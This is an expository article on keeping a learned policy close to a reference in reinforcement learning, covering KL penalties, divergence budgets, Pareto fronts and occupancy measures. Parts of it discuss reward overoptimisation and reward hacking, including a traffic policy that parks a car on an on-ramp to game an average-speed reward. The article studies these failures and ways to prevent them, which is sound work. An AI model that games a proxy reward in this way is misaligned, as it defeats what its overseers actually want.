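# Trade-offs between return and deviation from a reference policy in constrained reinforcement learning

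## Why a learned policy is kept close to a reference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback on its actions, without a list of correct answers. In many applications, the program starts from existing behaviour, such as a plant's current controller, a language model's answers to questions, or the way people play chess. Whoever runs the training usually wants to improve on that behaviour without straying too far from it. Allowing the program to stray further can raise its score, but it can also produce behaviour that scores well only because the scoring is wrong, or that loses something people relied on.

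Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out the standard vocabulary. At each step the learner observes a *state*, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *return* is the total reward that follows, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

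The action with the highest immediate reward may not lead to the highest return. In Bista's example, a drone that provides wireless coverage earns the most reward now by hovering over a dense crowd of users, but if its battery is low, it may earn a higher return by leaving to recharge.

The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a fixed policy that the trained policy is compared with; papers also call it the behaviour, anchor, base or prior policy. The *deviation* is the distance between the two under a stated measure. The default measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over actions chosen by the trained policy, of the log ratio of the trained policy's probability for the action to the reference's.

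D(π, π_ref) = average over a drawn from π of log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

The deviation is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and training changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. The deviation is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36 nats.

### Three settings

The first setting is an industrial controller. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) work on *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from recorded data and cannot try actions in the real system during training. Their test case is a simulated plant with three steering values, whose reward combines two conflicting quantities, fatigue and consumption. Each data set holds 100,000 interactions, logged while a simple controller ran the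 plant with some random actions mixed in. The reference is a neural network that they fit to the logged actions. Both the reference and the new policy give one action per state, so they measure deviation as the squared distance between the two actions. For example, if the reference would set a value to 0.2 and the new policy sets it to 0.5, the deviation on that value is 0.09.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a common simplification for language models, in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action, so the return is the reward for that reply. The reward comes from a rule, from another language model acting as judge, or from a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies how to score them. The reference is the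 model before reward training. A deviation is a reply that the reference would rarely have produced, such as one three times the usual length or one in an odd format that the judge happens to score highly.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) want a game player that is strong and still plays like a person. Their reference in chess is Maia, a family of networks that predict human moves, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players in one rating band. In the board game Diplomacy, without messages between players, they give each player a utility equal to its expected reward minus a constant times the KL divergence of its policy from a policy that imitates human play. A deviation here is a move that calculation favours but people seldom make.

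### Four reasons for staying close

A controller that learns from logs has to estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded, and those estimates are unreliable. When the aim is to minimise cost, some unrecorded controls get cost estimates that are too low, the minimisation selects those controls, and no new data arrive to correct the mistake (*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, 2025). Errors also build up over time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains this for a policy that imitates recorded actions and offers the result as a warning about offline learning in general. At any of H steps, a small error can carry the policy into a state that the data do not cover, where it may keep making errors for the rest of the run, so the expected total number of errors can grow with H² instead of H. The damage can be large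 in practice. On one of the plant data sets, Swazinna and colleagues cite a return of −243 for an earlier offline method, compared with −75 for the controller that produced the data. That method already constrained how far the new policy could move, and it had some of the best results on many of the other data sets.

**The reward is an imperfect proxy.** Even a perfectly estimated reward may be the wrong thing to maximise. The *true reward* is the quality that people want, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that no universally good reward function exists for chatbots and that training relies on the hope that the ratings of paid labellers in a controlled setting mirror what users want. A reward model also learns from replies that the initial model wrote, so it is most likely to be accurate near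 that model. Further away, according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of AI and human feedback, training can drift into low-quality or unnatural language that the reward model scores highly. Rewards that a program computes, such as exact-match checks, do not remove the problem. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, mentions a run with rewards of this kind in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A rise in the proxy reward alongside a fall in the true reward is usually called *overoptimisation*. Staying close to the reference is a limited remedy because, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a smaller region around the reference caps the harm a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy.

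**Staying close to the reference helps preserve existing abilities and conventions.** The reward usually covers only one of the many tasks the reference can do, and training on one task can make a model worse at others. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this in supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers and uses no reward. Updating all the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, raised its score on a chemistry test from 19.34 to 59.65 but cut its average on mathematics, coding and general reasoning from 42.22 to 33.60. In reward training, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that a larger KL penalty partly reduces such forgetting, though averaging the weights of the models before and after training worked better. The policy may also need to preserve a convention between people. Jacob and colleagues give the example of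 a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom about who goes first, however good its own solution might be.

A small total deviation from the original model can still damage the abilities one wants to preserve, so one has to test those abilities directly. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a comparison method that penalises drift during fine-tuning ended nearer to the original model than full fine-tuning did (0.079 against 0.113 on their KL measure), but its general average fell much further, to 16.32.

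**Operators trust familiar behaviour.** An engineer who has watched a controller for years knows what it does during a fault. Swazinna and colleagues argue that practitioners hesitate to use learned policies partly because a new policy may behave in unfamiliar ways, regardless of how well it performs. They therefore suggest starting deployment with a copy of the old behaviour and allowing more deviation in small steps.

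These reasons can call for very different amounts of closeness. Better coverage in the logs reduces the need for caution about estimates but does not fix a flawed reward. A more accurate reward model allows more movement on the tasks it scores but does not protect abilities it never scores. An operator's trust depends on experience, so the right limit for the first week may be too tight after a year. The limit also doesn't have to be the same everywhere. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), on fine-tuning models that have already had safety training, proposes a separate divergence limit for each training example, tight for examples that look risky and loose for the rest.

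In the plant experiments, the appropriate weight on return versus imitation varied widely within a single setting. Swazinna and colleagues train a policy with an adjustable weight, from 0 for pure imitation to 1 for pure pursuit of estimated return. To find where a cautious operator would stop, they raise the weight in steps of 0.05 until performance drops. This gave a weight of 1.0 for logs from a deliberately bad controller with 40% random actions, 0.2 for a mediocre controller with no random actions, and 0.35 for a well-tuned controller with 60% random actions. Three data sets are too few to separate the causes, but the pattern makes sense, since there is little reason to stay near a bad reference, and logs without variety contain little information about what else would work.

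Deviating slightly from the reference can even serve the purpose of staying close to it. When Jacob and colleagues added search to the strongest Maia network, the share of human moves it predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and many of the search settings they tried also won more games. The network was an imperfect copy of human play, and strong human players calculate ahead, as search does. Distance from the reference is therefore only a proxy for distance from what the reference represents, which in this case is human play.

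### Writing the trade-off down

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy and D(π, π_ref) its deviation. The *penalty* form charges for deviation:

maximise J(π) − β · D(π, π_ref)

The *penalty weight* β is the amount of return subtracted for each unit of deviation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a price on movement away from the reference, and a larger β keeps the policy closer. The *budget* form sets a ceiling instead:

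maximise J(π) subject to D(π, π_ref) ≤ K

Here K is the *deviation budget*, the largest deviation that the constraint allows. The penalty form is the Lagrangian of the budget form, so the two can have the same solution for a suitable β. When deviation is measured by KL divergence and each answer receives a single reward, the best policy under the penalty form has an exact formula.

An example with invented numbers shows which policy is chosen under each form. Suppose only four policies are available. The last three columns give return minus β times deviation.

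| Policy | Return | Deviation (nats) | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| A | 14 | 2 | 13 | **12** | 8 |
| B | 13 | 5 | 10.5 | 8 | −2 |
| C | 17 | 6 | **14** | 11 | −1 |

A penalty coefficient of 0.5 selects C, a coefficient of 1 selects A, and a coefficient of 3 keeps the reference. If deviation is instead capped at K nats, K = 1 allows only the reference, K = 3 selects A, and K = 6 selects C. K = 5 still selects A, leaving 3 nats unused.

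Neither form ever picks B, because A has more return and less deviation. One policy *dominates* another if it has at least as much return and no more deviation, and is strictly better on one of the two. The *Pareto front* is the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. In the table, it consists of the reference, A and C. Ranking these three requires a judgement about how much deviation is acceptable, which β or K then expresses. The front also depends on which policies have been trained, and a better algorithm may find one with more return than A at 2 nats. Researchers therefore often compare algorithms at a fixed KL distance from the initial model, a practice that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as seeking the most reward for the least divergence.

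### Limits on each update

Many algorithms contain a second kind of limit, which has almost the same mathematical form but a different purpose. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) caps the KL divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. The next update is then measured from the updated policy, with the full cap available again (*QUATRO*, 2026). Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a simpler approximation. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to a band around 1, for instance 0.8 to 1.2, so that the objective stops increasing once a favoured action's ratio rises above the band. According to *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), the purpose is to let training reuse data from the previous policy while keeping improvement stable.

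A policy can move far from its starting point even when each update is small. Suppose a controller draws a temperature from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one degree, and each update raises the mean by 0.1 degrees. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means, so each update produces a divergence of 0.005 nats, which is within a per-update limit of 0.01. After 100 updates, the mean has risen by 10 degrees and the divergence from the starting policy is 50 nats, 10,000 times that of a single update. Yuan and colleagues add that equal allowances at different points in training may not correspond to equal movement, because how strongly a change in the weights affects behaviour varies during training.

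A per-update limit also leaves the final solution unchanged. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves, for its own training method, that a penalty for deviating from the previous iterate preserves the solution of the unconstrained problem. A penalty for deviating from a fixed reference changes the solution by design. Of the four reasons for staying close to a reference, a per-update limit addresses only unreliable estimates, and only those that become valid again once fresh data arrive.

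Ackermann and colleagues study *reference resets*, in which the penalty measures deviation from a fixed model for a while and the trainer then replaces that model with the current one. If every stage uses the same reward and reaches its exact optimum, each stage multiplies its reference's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales them. Ten stages at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, so the configured β no longer describes how closely the final policy follows the original model. The extra movement need not do harm, and Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved the results on a summarisation task.

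Language-model training often limits both the change at each update and the total deviation from the initial model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used relative of PPO, clips probability ratios at each update, and its original version also penalizes KL divergence from the initial model. Some recent training runs omit this penalty but keep the clipping. Their logs may show small steps throughout even if the policy ends up far from the initial model, so measuring the total deviation requires keeping a copy of that model for comparison.

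## The best return attainable at each deviation

When a task ends after one answer and the reward for that answer is known, one can calculate the highest expected reward possible at each total deviation and the policy that attains it. No training method can do better at the same deviation, so trained policies can be compared against the resulting curve. The calculation works for any reward, including a proxy, in which case it gives the best attainable proxy score.

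In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best answer is also the rarest. The expected reward of the reference policy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35.

### The best policy for a given penalty weight

The penalty form asks for the policy π that maximises J(π) − β · D(π, π_ref). If π may be any probability distribution over the answers, the solution is

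π_β(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here r(a) is the reward of answer a, and Z is the sum of π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called *exponential tilting*. In the example with β = 1, the answers have weights 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × e = 0.68 and 0.05 × e² = 0.37. Dividing by their sum, Z = 1.75, gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The expected reward is now 0.81 and the deviation is 0.25 nats.

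*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(a) = β log[π_β(a)/π_ref(a)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective of an arbitrary policy π makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) − β · D(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β · D(π, π_β)

The term β log Z is the same for every π. The KL divergence D(π, π_β) is zero if π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the only optimum. Its score is β log Z. At β = 1, this score is 0.56, which is the expected reward of 0.81 minus a penalty of 0.25.

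The same identity shows that a policy's reward minus penalty falls short of the optimum by β times the policy's divergence from π_β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this to justify comparing training methods by this score, which at a fixed β ranks them by how close they come to π_β. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove a version for budgets, in which any policy that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best reward is within ε/β nats of the best policy. In the example, with a budget of 0.25 nats, any policy within the budget that earns 0.80 is within about 0.01 nats of π_β.

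Under this formula, an answer that the reference never gives keeps probability zero, however high its reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. The ideal solution therefore has no tendency to collapse onto one of several equally good answers. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β from another project is of little use unless the reward scales match. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, instead writes β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β there allows more deviation.

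### From one penalty weight to the whole curve

Repeating the calculation for other penalty weights gives the following policies.

| Penalty weight β | Probabilities of the three answers | Expected reward | Deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the reference) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
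| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

Each policy in the table has the smallest deviation of any policy with its expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this from an identity closely related to the one above. If some policy π earns exactly as much as π_β, the rewards cancel and

D(π, π_ref) = D(π_β, π_ref) + D(π, π_β)

so π deviates more than π_β unless the two are the same. There are no gaps between the tilted policies either. As β falls, the expected reward rises continuously from 0.35 towards 2, and every level in between belongs to some β. Sweeping β therefore traces the whole Pareto front. This argument needs the freedom to choose any distribution, and a penalty can skip parts of the front when only some policies are available. The front ends at 3.00 nats, or −ln 0.05, which is the deviation of always giving the best answer.

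An operator could also reach an expected reward of 0.81 by randomly sending about 45% of requests to the β = 0.5 policy and the rest to the reference. The overall answer probabilities would be 0.45, 0.29 and 0.26, with a deviation of about 0.27 nats. The β = 1 policy has the same expected reward at 0.25 nats, so it dominates the mixture. The mixture gives the worst and best answers more often than the β = 1 policy does, and the middle one less often.

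Randomising still helps explain the shape of the front. The mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of the two policies' rewards, but its deviation of 0.27 nats is far below the weighted average of their deviations, 0.49. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's deviation never exceeds the weighted average of the two policies' deviations. Mixing the policies at any two points on the front therefore gives results on or above the straight line between them, and the front is at least as high as those mixtures. This makes the best return *concave* in the deviation, so each further nat adds no more than the one before.

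The slope of this curve at π_β is the penalty weight β. Because π_β maximises reward minus β times deviation, no policy lies above the line of slope β through the point for π_β, and the curve touches the line there. At β = 1, allowing another 0.01 nats of deviation raises the best expected reward by about 0.01, and at β = 0.5 by about 0.005. The average slope between those two policies is 0.57/0.85, or 0.67 per nat, which falls between the two penalty weights as it should.

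The slope is infinite at the reference. For a small deviation K, the best gain in expected reward is about s√(2K), where s, the standard deviation of the reward under the reference, is 0.57 in the example. The first 0.05 nats add 0.20, while the last 1.89 nats add only 0.62.

Training usually covers many prompts, with a single β and the deviation averaged over all of them. The optimal policy then deviates more on prompts where doing so raises the reward most. It does not deviate on a prompt whose answers all have the same reward, but it may deviate by several times the average on a prompt with a rare but excellent answer. Capping the deviation on each prompt separately, as Yang and colleagues do in their formulation, prevents this concentration but cannot give a higher average reward at the same average deviation.

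### An upper bound from the spread of rewards

The exact curve depends on the full distribution of rewards under the reference. A simpler bound uses a single number σ. The reward is *sub-Gaussian with scale σ* under the reference if, for every number t,

average over a drawn from π_ref of exp(t · (r(a) − μ)) ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

where μ is the expected reward of the reference. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition says roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under that normal distribution. If it holds, no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than σ√(2K).

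Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove the bound with an entropy inequality. For any function f of the answer,

average of f under π ≤ D(π, π_ref) + log(average of exp(f) under π_ref)

This is the identity from the penalty problem, with f as the reward and β = 1, after dropping a divergence that cannot be negative. Now set f(a) = t · (r(a) − μ) for some positive t. The left side becomes t times the gain, J(π) − μ. On the right, the deviation is at most K, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the logarithm to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

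J(π) − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where each of its two terms equals σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues apply this to a model with normally distributed true rewards, where the amount of preference data sets a second limit.

Checking the bound on the example requires a value for σ. Any reward confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian with σ equal to half the interval's width, so σ = 1 is valid for rewards between 0 and 2. The smallest valid value, found by numerical search, is about 0.70.

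| Deviation (nats) | Best gain over the reference | Bound with σ = 1 | Bound with σ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| 3.00 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.72 |

The bound holds in every row. With σ = 1 it is roughly 45 to 65% too high, and with the smallest valid σ it almost meets the curve at 1.11 nats. Doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the deviation. Mroueh stresses that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the bound, which depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy. Larger gains would require heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian condition allows. Mroueh also notes that reward models usually have unbounded outputs, so σ cannot be derived from the range of their rewards.

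*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that π_β gains exactly β times the sum of two divergences, D(π_β, π_ref) and D(π_ref, π_β). At β = 1 in the example, that is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46. This formula is compatible with the bound and also gives square-root growth close to the reference, where both divergences are close to K and β is close to s/√(2K), so the gain is about s√(2K). The paper, however, presents the formula as disproving the square-root growth reported in earlier experiments.

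### When actions change later states

In a sequential problem, an action also determines which choices come later, so tilting by immediate reward is no longer optimal. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives the solution for a policy that maximises discounted reward minus β times the KL divergence at each state it visits:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

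V*(s) is the best attainable total from state s onwards, after subtracting all future penalties. The *long-run value* Q*(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average of V* over the possible next states. V*(s) equals β times the logarithm of the sum of π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β) over all actions.

Suppose the first answer in the example, with reward 0, leads to a second round with the same three choices, while the other two answers end the task. With β = 1 and no discounting, the second round is worth 0.56, the score calculated earlier. The long-run values in the first round are therefore 0.56, 1 and 2. The probability of choosing the first answer in that round rises from 0.40 to 0.54, although its immediate reward is still 0.

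Much of the one-decision theory carries over to sequential problems. A policy's shortfall is again β times its divergence from the optimum, now summed with discounting over the states it visits. The front stays concave because we can toss a coin at the start of a run to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Deviation from the reference also accumulates, so 0.01 nats at each of 100 steps adds up to 1 nat before discounting.

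Multiplying each complete run's probability under the reference by exp(return/β) gives the right policy only if actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, this tilting also raises the probability of lucky events that no policy controls, and Liu notes that the result is risk-seeking. For example, a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2 has an average return of 1. With β = 0.5, tilting gives it a value of 1.66, which ranks it above a certain reward of 1.5.

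This problem doesn't arise in text generation, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works out a case where the reference is a Markov chain, so each token depends only on the previous one, and the reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs of tokens. A backward calculation from the end of the sequence carries the future reward into each earlier step.

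In most applications the transition probabilities are unknown, so the long-run values must be estimated from data. Liu studies the favourable case in which the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as H³/ε² if ε is larger than β, and as H³/(βε) if ε is smaller, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of a run. At high accuracy, a larger penalty weight therefore reduces the number of samples needed to learn the best policy. Once the errors in the estimated values are small compared with β, halving them cuts the loss to about a quarter. Doubling H multiplies the number of samples by eight.

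### Why trained networks can fall short of the curve

The formula allows any distribution over answers, but nobody can compute it directly for a language model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that Z is a sum over every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Developers therefore train a network to approximate the solution, searching over the network's weights instead of over all distributions.

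A network may be unable to represent the tilted policy. Suppose a network in the three-answer example cannot distinguish the second and third answers, so their probabilities stay in the reference ratio of 5 to 1. It can still reach a return of 0.81, but at a deviation of 0.33 nats instead of 0.25, and its return cannot exceed 1.17 at any deviation. Even if a network can represent the solution, training may not find it, because training uses noisy estimates and stops after a limited number of updates.

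Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how far training falls short of the ideal curve. They estimated the curve without training, by sampling answers from the reference and weighting each by exp(r(a)/β). In the example, 1,000 samples would contain about 700, 250 and 50 of the three answers, and their weighted average reward is 0.81 when β = 1. The estimate gets worse as β shrinks, because a few rare, highly rewarded samples then carry most of the weight. With n samples, the estimated deviation also cannot exceed ln n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt, so their estimate cannot describe the curve beyond 9.2 nats.

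Experiments compared the curve with trained models on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and responding safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO and GRPO stayed well below the curve at every deviation tested, even when using the best run from a wide search over training settings. *Best-of-N*, which draws N answers from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward, stayed on or near the curve throughout. Similarly, best-of-3 in the small example earns 0.80 at 0.28 nats, where the curve reaches 0.83. However, best-of-N has to generate N answers for each one it returns, and the experiments went up to N = 10,000.

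Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap between trained models and the ideal curve to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Their experiments do not show whether the networks were unable to represent a better policy or training failed to find one. They also cover only two tasks with fairly small models, so they do not establish how large the gap is elsewhere. Still, when a trained model's reward levels off as its deviation grows, the training method may be the cause, and the ideal curve shows how much more reward was available at the same deviation.

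## Choosing the reference and the measure of deviation

The best attainable return at a given deviation depends on the reference policy and the measure of deviation. The curve in the previous section uses KL divergence from a fixed reference. Changing the reference or the measure can reverse which of two policies is closer to the reference.

### What each measure penalises

Most measures start from the ratio w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a), the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer a. KL divergence averages log w over answers from the trained policy. KL divergence in the opposite direction, D(π_ref, π), averages −log w over answers from the reference. The *chi-squared divergence* averages w itself over answers from the trained policy and subtracts 1. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is the share of probability that training has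 moved from some answers to others.

Names for the two directions of KL vary. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the default direction reverse KL, while *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls it forward KL, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

Suppose training raises the probability of one output from 0.000001 to 0.01 and scales all the others down slightly. The table compares this with the reverse change.

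| Measure | Output rises from 0.000001 to 0.01 | Output falls from 0.01 to 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL, D(π, π_ref) | 0.08 nats | 0.01 nats |
| KL, D(π_ref, π) | 0.01 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 0.01 |

Suppose training raises an output's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01, a 10,000-fold increase. Total variation measures only how much probability has moved. The default KL also depends on the size of the increase, but only through its logarithm, 9.2. The output contributes 0.01 × 9.2 = 0.092 nats, and the small decreases elsewhere bring the total down to 0.08. Chi-squared uses the full factor, so the output contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The opposite KL responds most to outputs that training suppresses, so it suits someone who wants to keep rare behaviour, such as a controller's response to a fault.

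The effect of a rare output depends on how wrong its reward can be. If the proxy overrates this output by 1,000 points, the error adds 0.001 to the reference's average reward and 10 to the trained policy's. Chi-squared limits this difference because the average of any quantity can change by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. Here the error has a standard deviation of about 1, so a chi-squared of 100 allows the full change of 10, while a cap of 0.01 would have limited it to 0.1. Total variation gives a similar limit only for quantities with a bounded range, and KL gives no limit when reward errors have heavy tails.

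Squared action distance, the measure in the plant experiments, penalises the size of a move but does not account for how unusual the new action is. Moving a steering value from 0.2 to 0.5 incurs the same penalty however often the old controller used 0.5 in similar states. If both policies add normal noise with standard deviation s to their actions, the KL divergence equals the squared distance divided by 2s². For the same move, the KL divergence is then 4.5 nats when s = 0.1 and 0.5 nats when s = 0.3.

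### How the measure changes the best policy

Wu and colleagues treat these measures together as *f-divergences*. One picks a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages f(w) over answers from the reference. The choice f(w) = w log w gives the default KL, −log w gives the opposite KL, and (w − 1)² gives chi-squared. Under suitable conditions, the policy that maximises reward minus β times the divergence is

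π(a) = π_ref(a) · g((r(a) − λ)/β)

Here g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For KL, g is an exponential, and the formula becomes the exponential tilting of the previous section. Adding chi-squared to KL makes the derivative log w + 2w − 1. For large w the 2w term dominates, so a very high reward multiplies an answer's probability roughly in proportion to that reward instead of exponentially.

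Pure chi-squared gives w = 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), which can be negative for an answer with low reward. The true optimum then gives that answer zero probability. Wu and colleagues therefore exclude pure chi-squared and total variation from their analysis but keep the mixture of chi-squared and KL.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows the effect. Among policies that earn 0.81, the one with the least KL has probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, and the one with the least chi-squared has probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.17. The chi-squared policy chooses the rare answer less often and the middle one more often, which helps if the rare answer's high reward is a mistake and hurts if it is correct.

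Wu and colleagues also prove that a learner who receives one preference between two answers per round can keep its *regret* to the order of log T after T rounds. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy under the chosen divergence. The bound contains a constant that depends on f, the largest value of g′/g. Working this out gives 1 for KL, less than 1 for the mixture with chi-squared, and a value as large as the largest ratio w for the opposite KL. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a known, finite set of candidates, so the learner can eventually identify it. The result therefore doesn't show which divergence works best with a reward that stays wrong.

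### Comparing actions or visited states

In a sequential task, a small change in actions can greatly change where the system ends up. Suppose that at each step the reference has a 0.1% chance of taking an action that shuts a plant down for good, and the new policy has a 0.5% chance. The KL divergence between their action distributions is 0.004 nats per step while the plant runs. But after 200 steps, the chance that the plant is down is 63% under the new policy, compared with 18% under the reference.

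The *occupancy measure* of a policy captures this difference. It gives the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the policy spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · sum over steps t of γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for penalising the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the learned policy and the reference. It defines a usable proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under normal driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed parks a car on the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely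 while the cars behind the parked one wait forever.

Their main theorem bounds the true gain from below. Write σ_R and σ_P for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference, and let gains be per step, on the same scale as μ. Then

true gain/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain/σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof scales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the chi-squared limit described earlier, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from r times the true reward, and dividing by r gives the theorem. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a chi-squared of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19 standard deviations, while a chi-squared of 4 allows a loss of up to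 0.25.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on the average per-step divergence between actions can give such a guarantee for all tasks. They fix the penalty, then construct a task long enough for the guarantee to fail. In that task, the new policy doubles a tiny chance of leaving a good state, which adds almost nothing to the per-step penalty but lowers the true reward.

Computing occupancy measures directly is infeasible in a large environment, so the method trains a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the new policy's state–action pairs from the reference's. The discriminator's output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. The method then subtracts a penalty based on this ratio from the proxy reward, updates the policy with PPO, and repeats.

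The experiments cover traffic control, lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients, a small grid world and a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
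|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

The evidence for occupancy penalties is stronger than the evidence for chi-squared. In the insulin task, action penalties did not improve on the reference, while both occupancy penalties cut the health risk by about a third. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid world. When the penalty compared only states, KL had the better median in the traffic and pandemic tasks, although its traffic runs varied widely.

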